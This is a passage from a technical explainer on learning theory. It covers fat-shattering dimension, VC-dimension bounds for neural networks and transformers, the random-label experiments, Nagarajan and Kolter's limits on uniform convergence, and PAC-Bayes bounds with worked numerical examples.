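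Yet the class is easy to learn from. For any non-decreasing function f and height t, the readings x with f(x) > t form a ray, and f(x) is the fraction of heights between 0 and 1 whose ray contains x. So every non-decreasing function is an average of cut-off rules, which have VC dimension 1. If the sample gives nearly the right frequency for every cut-off, it also gives nearly the right average for every non-decreasing function. A finite pseudo-dimension is therefore sufficient for uniform convergence but not necessary.

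The pseudo-dimension fails here because it counts deviations of any size. The fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced, ignores deviations smaller than a chosen scale γ. A class fat-shatters a set of inputs at scale γ if each input can be assigned a level such that, for every labelling of the inputs as "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least γ above the level at each input labelled "above" and at least γ below it at each input labelled "below". The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest such set. It never exceeds the pseudo-dimension, and it never increases as γ rises.

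For non-decreasing functions, the pattern "above, below" at two neighbouring readings limits how close the levels can be. The function must be at least γ above the first level at the first reading and at least γ below the second level at the second. Since it cannot fall in between, the second level must be at least 2γ higher than the first. The lowest level must also be at least γ, and the highest at most 1 − γ. At most 1/(2γ) levels fit in this range, so the dimension is 1/(2γ), rounded down. It is 10 at γ = 0.05 and 50 at γ = 0.01. The covering number also grows as the scale ε shrinks. According to the UC San Diego notes, its logarithm is at most a constant divided by ε, which is far more than d ln(1/ε) when ε is small, but still finite and independent of m.

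### Many parameters, small coefficients

The fat-shattering dimension can also be much smaller than the number of parameters. Consider linear functions h(x) = w·x, where the vector of coefficients w has length at most B and every input x has length at most R. Suppose they fat-shatter n inputs at scale γ. Choose a sign for each input, with plus meaning "above" and minus meaning "below". One function in the class follows this pattern and another follows the opposite one. At every input, their predictions differ by at least 2γ in the direction of the sign. Adding up these differences cancels the levels and gives

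(w − w′) · (±x₁ ± x₂ … ± xₙ) ≥ 2nγ,

where w and w′ are the coefficients of the two functions. Since w − w′ has length at most 2B, the signed sum of inputs must have length at least nγ/B, and this must be true for every choice of signs. But if coin tosses decide the signs, the products of different inputs cancel on average, and the expected squared length of the sum is at most nR². Therefore n²γ²/B² ≤ nR², or

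n ≤ (BR/γ)².

The bound does not depend on the number of coefficients. With B and R both equal to 1, the fat-shattering dimension at scale 0.1 is at most 100, whether the function has a thousand coefficients or a million. MLweb's *Fat-shattering dimension* notes that one can use the dimension to derive error bounds for classifiers based on their margin, which is how far a score lies from the decision threshold.

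The earlier method of bounding how well a class can fit random labels uses the same signed sum. If the true values also lie between −1 and 1, it limits the amount by which true error exceeds training error to

2/√m + 2 √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

For 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.014, again for any number of coefficients.

The limits on length are restrictive, though. If each of 1,000 features can be as large as 1, an input can have length about 32. With B = 1, the formula then gives an upper limit of 100,000 on the dimension at scale 0.1, so the pseudo-dimension of 1,000 is the better limit. Anthony and Bartlett conclude that there are two distinct ways to restrict the complexity of a neural network, by limiting the number of its parameters or by limiting their size.

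### Adding functions together

Ignoring scale causes another problem when functions are added together. Srebro and colleagues encountered it while studying how to predict users' ratings of items from a table with most of its entries missing. A common method fills in the table with a matrix of low rank k, which is a sum of k matrices of rank 1. They proved that the pseudo-dimension of a sum of k functions cannot, in general, be bounded by multiplying the pseudo-dimension of the original class by something like k, because the sums of pairs of functions from a class of pseudo-dimension at most five can have infinite pseudo-dimension.

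In the example, the inputs are the positive integers. Each finite set of positive integers has its own code number A and two functions. The first is g(x) = 2^(xA), and the second, f(x), equals g(x) + 1 when x is in the set and g(x) otherwise. The class contains all multiples of these functions. Since f − g is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere, sums of two functions in the class can pick out any finite set.

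The class itself is much poorer. Functions with different codes grow at such different rates that their graphs cross at most once, and two multiples of the same function never cross. To shatter six inputs, the class would need three functions, every two of which cross at least twice. Among any three functions in the class, two either have different codes or are multiples of the same function, so the class cannot shatter six inputs.

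For matrices of rank at most k, Srebro and colleagues instead counted how many patterns of "above" and "below" the entries can produce. For n users and m items, they bounded the pseudo-dimension by k(n + m) log₂(16em/k). With 10,000 users, 1,000 items and rank 5, the bound is about 720,000, while the table has ten million entries.

The example depends on adding 1 to numbers that grow exponentially. When the functions have a bounded range, the fat-shattering dimension of a combined class can be bounded using the dimensions of the original classes. *Fat-shattering dimension of k-fold aggregations* shows that if k classes each have dimension d at a somewhat finer scale, then taking the mean, maximum or median of one function from each gives a class of dimension at most about dk, up to logarithmic factors.

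### The exact scale

*Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) proved that a class of functions with values between 0 and 1 has uniform convergence exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Bartlett, Long and Williamson, 1994) showed that the same condition characterises agnostic learning with the loss |h(x) − y|. These results are the real-valued counterpart of the fundamental theorem for yes/no rules.

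The equivalence for learning holds only in the agnostic setting. If the labels are exact, every function could encode its identity in the low-order decimal digits of its values. A single example would then identify the whole function, even in a class that fat-shatters sets of every size.

A class may have finite dimension at coarse scales but not at fine ones, which limits the accuracy it allows. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved that finite dimension at scale γ guarantees uniform convergence to within 24γ, and that infinite dimension rules out anything better than γ. *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (Bartlett and Long, 2023), a 1998 paper reissued with a correction, narrowed the gap between these bounds to a factor of two. Long closed the remaining gap for learning in 2001, and *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026)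 closed it for uniform convergence.

Their theorem is easiest to state in terms of the gap between "above" and "below", which is 2γ in the definition used so far. For any class of bounded functions and any width w > 0, the following are equivalent:

- The fat-shattering dimension is finite for every gap larger than w.
- With enough data, training averages lie within w + ε of true averages for all functions in the class at once, for every ε > 0.
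- With enough data, an agnostic learner comes within w/2 + ε of the best function in the class, for every ε > 0.

A large shattered set shows why the limits are w and w/2. On such a set, some function is low at every input in the sample and high at all the others, so its training average is too low by about w. But a learner can predict the level halfway between high and low, which is only w/2 from each.

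The older proofs lost their factor of two by bounding packing numbers and converting them into covering numbers. Aiyer and colleagues built the cover directly. Suppose the functions take values between −0.5 and 0.5 and w = 0.1. Each function marks a patient "high" if its value is at least 0.05 and "low" if it is at most −0.05, and leaves the rest unmarked. The fat-shattering dimension limits how rich these partial labellings can be. An earlier theorem supplies a fairly short list of complete labellings such that, for each function, at least one labelling on the list agrees with all of its marks.

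A patient labelled high in the complete labelling must have a value above −0.05, which shrinks the range of possible values from 1 to 0.55. Repeating the step shrinks it to 0.325, then to about 0.21, and eventually to nearly 0.1. The middle of the final range is within about w/2 of the function's value. The logarithm of the number of functions in this cover grows only like (ln m)², so the exponential term in the ghost-sample argument still decreases faster than the cover grows.

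A proof by Aiyer and colleagues about generative models, which produce new images or text, depends on removing the old factor of two. One way to measure how far a model's output is from real data is to take a class of test functions and find the largest difference between any function's average on the output and its average on the real data. Aiyer and colleagues proved that every bounded measure of this kind falls into one of two groups. For some, a sample of real data is enough to estimate the distance as accurately as desired. For the others, a sample can still be used to choose between two models, but the chosen model may be up to three times as far from the real data as the other, and no method can guarantee a smaller factor.

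In October 2026, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues removed the extra logarithms from Aiyer and colleagues' sample size by using chaining with covers at the sharp scale. If a class has fat-shattering dimension d at gap w, a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough for uniform convergence to within w + ε. This is the same order as for yes/no rules of VC dimension d, and for every w below 1 and every d, some class needs a sample this large.

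## What do VC bounds say about neural networks?

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−total)), a smooth version of the threshold. The sign of the last unit's total gives a yes/no answer.

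The VC dimension of a linear classifier equals its number of weights. A neural network's VC dimension can be much larger than its number of weights, and it depends on the activation function.

### Counting a network's labellings

To bound the growth function, we fix m inputs, let the weights vary, and count the labellings the network can produce. With ReLU units, the output is not a polynomial in the weights, because each unit switches between two formulas. It becomes one if we fix which units are on (have a positive total) for each input. For example, if a network has two hidden units and only the first is on, the output is that unit's total times its outgoing weight, plus a constant. This is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights.

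Hugh Warren showed in 1968 how to count the sign patterns of polynomials. In the version that Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) use in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, m polynomials of degree at most D in n variables, with n no larger than m, have at most

2 (2emD/n)^n

different patterns of signs. The case of one variable shows why there is a limit. Each polynomial has at most D roots, so m of them have at most mD roots in total. These roots cut the line into at most mD + 1 intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. The one-parameter sine rules escape this limit because a sine crosses zero infinitely often.

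The proof works through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, every unit's total is linear in the weights, so Warren's theorem limits the number of on/off patterns across all units and all m inputs. Each pattern corresponds to a region of weight space. Within a region, the totals in the second layer are polynomials of degree 2, so the theorem applies again and divides the region into smaller ones. In layer i the degree is i. Multiplying the counts for all L layers gives

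Π(m) ≤ the product over i of 2 (2em·i·kᵢ/Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ is the number of weights in layers 1 to i. If the network shatters d inputs, 2^d can be no larger than this bound at m = d. The left side grows exponentially in d and the right side only polynomially, which limits d.

Depth raises the bound because the totals in each layer depend on all the earlier weights, so a weight in the first layer adds 1 to the exponent for every layer of the network. For W weights and L layers, the exponents add up to at most WL, and the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W. With threshold units, each layer outputs only zeros and ones, which are constant within a region. The next layer's totals therefore depend only on its own weights, and each weight adds 1 to the exponents only once. The VC dimension of a threshold network is at most of order W log W, and some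 networks reach this order.

### Hiding labels in the digits of a weight

For ReLU networks, Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order WL log(W/L), using a trick similar to the one used with the sine rules. To shatter a set of inputs arranged in n rows and r columns, we write the r desired labels in each row as the binary digits of one number, and use the n numbers as weights. The first layer selects the number for the input's row. The later layers strip off the digits a few at a time, and the network outputs the digit for the input's column.

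A ReLU network needs more layers or weights to extract later digits, whereas the sine function can extract any digit in one step. The same paper proves that the network can extract at most about L log(W/L) digits, so extracting digits this way cannot give a better lower bound. The upper and lower bounds agree up to constants unless the network has almost as many layers as weights. For a network with a fixed architecture, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension, so the same results apply to networks that predict numbers.

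Warren's theorem does not apply to sigmoid networks, because their outputs contain exponentials. In 1997 Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre instead used a theorem by Askold Khovanskii, which limits the number of separate pieces in a set defined by polynomials and exponentials. The logarithm of that limit grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Karpinski and Macintyre's bound on the VC dimension of a network with W weights and U units is of order W²U², which is 9 × 10¹⁸ for a million weights and 3,000 units.

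### Transformers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the same weights at every position. In its attention layers, each position computes a score for every earlier position, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, bound the VC dimension for hard attention, where a position takes information only from the position with the highest score, or averages over those that tie. Which position has the highest score is a discrete choice, like whether a ReLU unit is on, and it is determined by the signs of the differences between scores. Once all the discrete choices are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights. The number of score comparisons grows like T³, but it enters the bound only through its logarithm,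 so the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW).

The proof of the lower bound, which is of order LW log(TW/L), uses the context as a table. With 1,025 tokens, the table has room for all 1,024 possible labellings of ten inputs. The weights store only the address of the right entry, and one attention lookup retrieves the entry. With a million tokens, one lookup can supply 19 labels instead of ten. The number of examples needed in the worst case therefore grows only slowly with context length.

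Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to transformers that write out a chain of intermediate tokens before answering. If the training data include the whole chain, a learner can choose any transformer that reproduces every step. No other way of learning from the chains needs fewer examples in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

Real transformers use softmax attention, which weights every position by the exponential of its score and approaches hard attention as the differences between scores become very large. Yang and colleagues also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, and do not train the codes that mark each token's position.

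In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) use Khovanskii's theorem to handle softmax and layer normalisation. They show that the VC dimension of a fixed-size transformer grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length n. They also construct a transformer that can give any desired answer for each possible number of ones in a string of n bits, so its VC dimension grows at least in proportion to n. That is much faster than log T, but the construction uses different position codes for different functions, which the hard-attention result does not allow, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from softmax.

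### A million weights and 60,000 images

Suppose a ReLU network has 3,000 units and a million weights, spread evenly over ten layers. We train it to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using 60,000 images, the size of the MNIST training set. The explicit formula from Bartlett and colleagues, whose exponents add up to 5.5 million for this network, gives a VC dimension of at most about 123 million. With threshold units, the limit would be about 19 million.

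If the VC dimension were 123 million and δ = 0.05, the VC inequality's bound on the gap between training error and true error would fall below 1 only with about 5.4 billion images. The bound from counting the settings of a million 32-bit weights would fall below 1 with about 11 million. The data set has 60,000 images, so both bounds are vacuous.

These figures use an upper bound on the VC dimension, so the true value could be lower, but for some networks of this size it is still far too high. The digit-reading construction gives a network with eight layers and a million weights that shatters about 10.9 million inputs, though each input needs over 900,000 features.

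A simpler construction works for ordinary images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) prove in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + k weights can fit any labels on any m distinct inputs with k features. The network projects the inputs onto a line, and each hidden unit switches on just before one of them. Only the first unit is on for the first input, so its outgoing weight can set that output. Each later input turns on one more unit, whose outgoing weight can correct the new output without changing the earlier ones. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a million weights are enough to fit any labelling of 499,608 distinct images.

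For such a class, Π(2m) is 2^120,000 when m = 60,000, and the VC inequality limits the gap to

√( 8 × (120,000 ln 2 + 4.4) / 60,000 ) ≈ 3.33.

Better constants would not make the VC bound informative, because a class that can fit every labelling of the sample can also fit random labels. Its training error is then zero, while its true error is 50%.

### Training on random labels

Constructions like these show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training standard image networks on the real data and again after replacing every label with a random one, keeping the architecture and training settings the same.

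The first data set was CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images in ten categories. A small Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy whether the labels were real or random. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on real labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing would achieve. The second data set was ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%. With real labels and the same settings, its test accuracy was 59.80%.

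Fitting random labels took only slightly longer than fitting real ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

The usual explanation for good generalisation in large models was regularisation, which means discouraging complicated fits, for example by penalising large weights (weight decay). On ImageNet, turning off all regularisation lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. However, AlexNet, a smaller network, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10 when trained with weight decay.

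A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples cannot explain why the gap on CIFAR10 was only 14 points with real labels. Such a bound is the same for both runs, so it must be at least 90 points, the gap with random labels. Bounds based on VC dimension have this problem, and so do bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes, whatever the labels are. The experiments do not rule out explanations based on bounds that depend on the labels or on the weights that training finds.

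The same puzzle arises outside deep networks. Zhang and colleagues also fitted MNIST exactly by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each training image. This method can fit any labels, yet its test error was 1.2%.

### Restricting the class to what training finds

A natural response is to shrink the class. Even if training can fit random labels, it finds different weights when the labels are real, and those weights may form a much smaller class. Many later bounds describe such a class by the size of the trained weights or their distance from their initial values.

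Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, began by checking how these bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes m, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), but the weights moved further from their starting point as m grew, and the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 3.3 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

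Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that, in some cases, no choice of class can help. In their simplest example, the labels are +1 and −1. Each input consists of a signal, which points in opposite directions for the two labels, and D coordinates of random noise, where D is much larger than m. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds up the training inputs, reversing the sign of those labelled −1. The weights therefore contain the useful signal direction and the sum of m noise vectors.

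On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score in the right direction. The new input's noise is nearly at right angles to the noise in the training inputs, so if D is 1,000 times m, it shifts the score by about 1 on average, and the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the score is higher because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds about 32 in the right direction, for a total of about 36.

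If we reverse the noise in every training input but keep the signals and labels the same, the score becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example in the altered sample wrong. But the noise is symmetric, so this sample was just as likely to occur as the original.

This prevents uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. A uniform bound may ignore a share δ of possible samples, but it must ignore the same samples for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad sample, and together the bad samples are as common as the samples that produced the classifiers. If δ is at most 1/4, there is some sample for which the bound ignores neither the sample nor its reversed partner. The classifier trained on the first has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the second. The uniform bound is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that training finds,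 all with low true error.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network classified points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. After training the network, they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on fresh test points was low and fell as m grew. They conjecture that training generally finds a simple boundary with many tiny distortions around the training data, which rarely affect new inputs.

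This does not contradict the fundamental theorem, under which every PAC learnable class has uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that PAC learnability is a condition on a whole learning problem, while the question about deep learning concerns one algorithm on one distribution. In the linear example, the class of all linear classifiers has more dimensions than there are examples. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at that sample size, and training succeeds because the distribution suits the algorithm.

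### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

In the counterexample, a good classifier performs badly on an unlucky sample. The main concern in learning is the opposite error, where a bad classifier performs well on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof would not apply to a bound that covered only this second kind of error, but argue that existing methods, including PAC-Bayes, still have the problem in their examples.

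*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to one-sided bounds, assuming that the bound must work for a family of distributions instead of just one. The assumption is reasonable, because someone who already knew the signal's direction would not need to learn it. In the linear example, if the signal might point either way, the class must also include classifiers trained on data with the opposite signal. Suppose one of these was trained with the same noise as ours. On our sample, its signal part contributes −4 and its noise part 32, so it makes no mistakes. On new data the noise part has little effect, so the classifier is nearly always wrong.

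Glasgow and colleagues also prove that training can succeed in such cases, using the margin, which is the smallest distance between a training example and the decision boundary. In a similar linear problem and in one with a two-layer network, every classifier with nearly the largest possible margin has a low true error if the signal is strong enough, but one with half the largest margin can fail completely. Ordinary margin bounds don't capture this sharp difference because they improve only gradually as the margin grows.

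*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) bounds the trained predictor's error using a surrogate that behaves much like it but belongs to a class with uniform convergence. The paper uses uniform convergence to bound the surrogate's error and other methods to bound the difference in error between the two predictors. In linear regression with more features than examples, the surrogate is the predictor that training would have found if the labels had contained no noise. For a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training data is enough to obtain a suitable surrogate.

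Another approach, which Glasgow and colleagues attribute to two papers on linear regression, considers only predictors that fit the current sample perfectly. This removes the counterexample's unlucky pairs, because the classifier in each pair gets every example in the reversed sample wrong. A later paper found that such bounds can still be loose.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove their result only for constructed problems, and its extension to deep networks in general is a conjecture. They add that uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularisation.

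### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse argues that VC theory does apply to neural networks. The theorems are correct, but they describe the worst case over all labellings a network can express and all distributions of inputs. Some labellings, such as random ones, do need as much data as the bounds require. Skalse suggests assuming a probability distribution over the functions the learner might have to learn, so that a bound could give less weight to labellings that never occur in practice.

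The VC bound for a large network is vacuous because the network can actually produce a huge number of labellings. This capacity explains the random-label experiments well. Redundancy among the weights does not raise the VC dimension, although it plays a large part in other accounts, such as singular learning theory.

Uniform bounds can be useless even when the true function is simple. Skalse also suggests that VC theory might still apply if the true function usually came from a much simpler subclass and the learner searched that subclass. But in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the true function is as simple as possible and the distribution is fixed, yet the classifiers that training finds do not form a class with a useful uniform bound. A theory of typical cases would therefore also have to explain why the memorised noise does so little harm on new data.

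Many theorists have turned from bounds for a whole architecture to properties of the individual trained network, such as its margin, how far one can compress it, or how much its weights can change without affecting its answers. These properties can differ between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, whereas an architecture's VC dimension is the same for both. However, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) objects that calling such a property "simplicity" does not explain generalisation unless a theorem connects the property to it.

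A result from Zhang and colleagues supports their caution about using coefficient size to explain generalisation. Adding a preprocessing step to their linear method on MNIST halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but increased the size of the solution's coefficient vector from about 220 to 390. If smaller coefficients meant better generalisation, the error should have risen. PAC-Bayes does provide theorems about distributions centred on individual trained networks, and for some real networks its bounds are below 1.

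## How does PAC-Bayes bound error without counting hypotheses?

PAC-Bayes bounds the average error over a probability distribution on hypotheses, whereas VC theory bounds the error of every hypothesis in a class. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a distribution P over the hypotheses, called the prior. After seeing the data, it chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, which normally favours hypotheses that fit well. For each new case, it draws a hypothesis at random from Q and uses that hypothesis to predict. This randomised predictor is called the Gibbs classifier.

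Let L̂(Q) and L(Q) be the averages under Q of the training error and the true error. The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses to which P gave little weight. If m is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ every distribution Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

The number of hypotheses does not appear in the bound, so the class can be infinite. Alquier (2025) gives the theorem in this form in *PAC-Bayes bounds* and names it after McAllester. McAllester's 1999 version had ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln m + 8 in place of ln(2√m/δ). For m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, McAllester's term is 39.8 and the newer one is 9.4. The newer term comes from Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*.

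### The proof in four steps

The proof measures the gap between training error and true error with the KL divergence between two biased coins,

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For each hypothesis h, let Δ(h) = m · kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)). This is large when the sample is misleading about h.

We begin with a change of measure, which turns a statement about Q into one about P. For any Q,

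(average of Δ under Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^Δ under P).

The average of e^Δ under P is at least the average of e^Δ · P(h)/Q(h) under Q, which equals the average under Q of exp(Δ − ln(Q(h)/P(h))). By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which here is exp(average of Δ under Q − KL(Q‖P)). Taking logarithms gives the claim.

Next we need the exponential moment, the expected value of e^Δ(h) over samples for a single fixed hypothesis. If h has true error L, it makes k mistakes on m examples with probability C(m, k) L^k (1 − L)^(m−k). Multiplying this by e^Δ cancels every L and leaves C(m, k) (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k). The expected value is the sum of these terms over k, so it is the same for every true error except 0 and 1, where it is 1. There are m + 1 terms, most of them of order 1/√m. Maurer shows that they add up to at most 2√m,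 and uses convexity to extend the result from yes/no losses to any loss between 0 and 1.

The third step exchanges two expectations. For each hypothesis, the expected value of e^Δ over samples is at most 2√m, so the same bound holds on average over P. Since P does not depend on the sample, we can instead average over hypotheses first and samples second. The average of e^Δ under P therefore has an expected value of at most 2√m over samples. We could not exchange the expectations this way with Q, because Q depends on the sample.

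Finally, Markov's inequality shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^Δ under P is at most 2√m/δ. Putting this into the change of measure gives, for every Q,

(average of kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) under Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

Only this last step can fail on an unlucky sample, and whether it fails does not depend on Q. The theorem therefore holds for all posteriors at once, so the learner can search for the best one.

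Because kl is convex, kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) is no larger than the average on the left. Pinsker's inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)², then gives the stated bound.

### Two other forms

Omitting Pinsker's inequality leaves the Seeger–Langford form,

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

The largest L(Q) this allows is easy to compute numerically. The improvement over the square-root form is greatest when the training error is near zero. If the training error is exactly zero, KL(Q‖P) is 1,000 and m is 100,000, the square-root form limits the true error to 7.1% and this one limits it to 1.0%. The difference arises because rare errors have a small variance, which also explains the difference between the agnostic and realizable bounds for finite classes.

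Olivier Catoni's form has an extra parameter λ > 0, which the learner fixes in advance:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(8m) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The proof uses the same four steps, with Δ(h) = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)) and Hoeffding's lemma to bound the exponential moment. The term in √m disappears, but the best λ depends on Q. Alquier handles this by trying a list of values and dividing δ among them.

Catoni's form also gives an explicit formula for the best posterior, the Gibbs posterior, which weights each h in proportion to P(h) exp(−λL̂(h)). If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that h gave to the observed label, and λ = m, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. That loss is unbounded, so the theorem does not apply to it without changes. For yes/no losses, the theorem holds for any Q, Bayesian or not.

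Other choices of Δ give other bounds. According to Alquier, none of them seems able to beat the Seeger–Langford form on average by more than the effect of its ln(2√m) term.

### Why the predictor is random

The finite-class bound is a special case. Let P give each hypothesis in H the weight 1/|H|, and let Q put all its weight on the hypothesis h that the learner chose. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) = ln|H|, and the theorem gives the earlier bound with an extra ln(2√m). Alquier shows that Catoni's form removes this difference if λ = √(8m ln(|H|/δ)). If the prior weights are unequal, the divergence is still ln(1/P(h)), as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) remarks. This is the same term as in the weighted union bound.

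The posterior Q can also spread its weight over many hypotheses. If 1,000 of them fit the data equally well, weighting them equally reduces the divergence to ln(|H|/1,000), whereas the union bound for each one still contains the full ln|H|.

If the parameters are continuous and the prior P has a density, P gives every single point probability zero, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite when the posterior Q puts all its weight on one point. Q therefore has to spread its weight over a region, which makes the predictor random.

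Suppose the prior for the clinic's blood test is uniform over the instrument's scale and some cut-off separates the sick from the healthy perfectly. Every cut-off between the highest healthy reading and the lowest sick one fits the records, so let Q be uniform over this gap. The divergence is ln(scale/gap). If the patients' readings are spread evenly over the scale, the gap containing the true cut-off covers about 2/m of the scale on average, so the divergence is about ln(m/2). With ε and δ both at 0.05, the Seeger–Langford form requires about 216 patients. The geometric proof required 60, the count of 32-bit cut-offs 504, and the general VC formula 1,284.

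If all the readings fell within a thousandth of the scale, the guarantee would still hold, but the divergence would rise by ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the clinic would need about 366 patients.

### A linear classifier with noisy coefficients

For the linear classifier with p = 1,000 coefficients, let the prior draw each coefficient independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose training on the 100,000 examples produces the coefficient vector w, with squared length 100. The posterior adds independent normal noise of standard deviation s to each coefficient of w. The divergence between these two distributions is

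KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/2 + (p/2)(s² − 1 − ln s²).

With s = 0.1 the divergence is 1,858, of which 1,808 comes from the narrowness of the posterior and 50 from the distance between w and the centre of the prior. The divergence amounts to about 2.7 bits per coefficient, compared with 32 in the earlier rounding argument, and the added term in the square-root bound is 0.097. With s = 0.5 the divergence falls to 368 and the added term to 0.043.

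But wider noise also makes the classifier worse, and the theorem adds its term to the training error of the noisy classifier, not of w. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over all directions and w makes no training errors. With s = 0.1, the noise vector has length 3.2, while w has length 10, and the two are nearly at right angles. The noise therefore tilts w by about 17.5 degrees, which changes the answer on 17.5/180, or 9.7%, of inputs. The added term is also 9.7%, so the bound on the true error is about 19%. With s = 0.5, the noise vector is longer than w and changes 32% of the answers, so the bound is 36% despite the smaller added term.

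The learner can do much better here by rescaling w, since only its direction affects the answers. If w has length 31.6, which is typical of a draw from this prior, and s = 0.01, the noise changes 0.3% of the answers. The divergence rises to 4,605, but the Seeger–Langford form bounds the true error at 5.7%. The classical VC bound for a linear classifier with no training errors was 18%. The VC bound holds for any distribution of inputs, though, while the 5.7% figure depends on few inputs lying close to the boundary. If most of them did, even slight noise would cause many mistakes.

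For models in general, Alquier explains the trade-off using flat and sharp minima of the training error. At a flat minimum, the parameters can move a long way before the error rises, so the posterior can be wide and the divergence small, whereas the posterior has to be narrow at a sharp one. To get bounds for real neural networks, researchers use this by adjusting the width of the posterior, often separately for each weight.

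### Returning to one deterministic predictor

A clinic may not want a rule that can give the same patient different diagnoses on different days. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) describes one remedy, a majority vote that weights each hypothesis by its probability under Q. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012) notes that when such a vote gets a yes/no label wrong, hypotheses with at least half the total weight also get it wrong. By Markov's inequality, the vote's true error is therefore at most 2L(Q).

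For the noisy linear classifier, the noise is symmetric, so more than half of the noisy classifiers agree with w on any input that is not exactly on the boundary. The majority vote therefore makes the same predictions as w, and in the example the true error of w is at most 11.4%.

The majority vote's error rate is sometimes exactly twice L(Q). If half the hypotheses, by weight, are wrong about the same 20% of patients and the rest are never wrong, L(Q) is 10% and ties can make the vote wrong 20% of the time. But if three equally weighted hypotheses are each wrong about a different 10% of patients, L(Q) is still 10% and the vote is never wrong. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) derives its first bound on the vote from the bound on L(Q).

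When predictions are numbers and the loss is convex, such as |h(x) − y|, the learner can average the predictions instead. By Jensen's inequality, the average predictor's true error is at most L(Q), with no factor of 2.

One can also draw a single hypothesis h from Q and keep it. Alquier proves that Catoni's bound holds for h if ln(Q(h)/P(h)) replaces its average over Q, KL(Q‖P). The failure probability δ then covers unlucky draws of h as well as unlucky samples. For the linear classifier with squared length 100 and s = 0.1, this logarithm has a mean of 1,858 and a standard deviation of about 22, so the added term for a single draw is usually close to the added term for the average.

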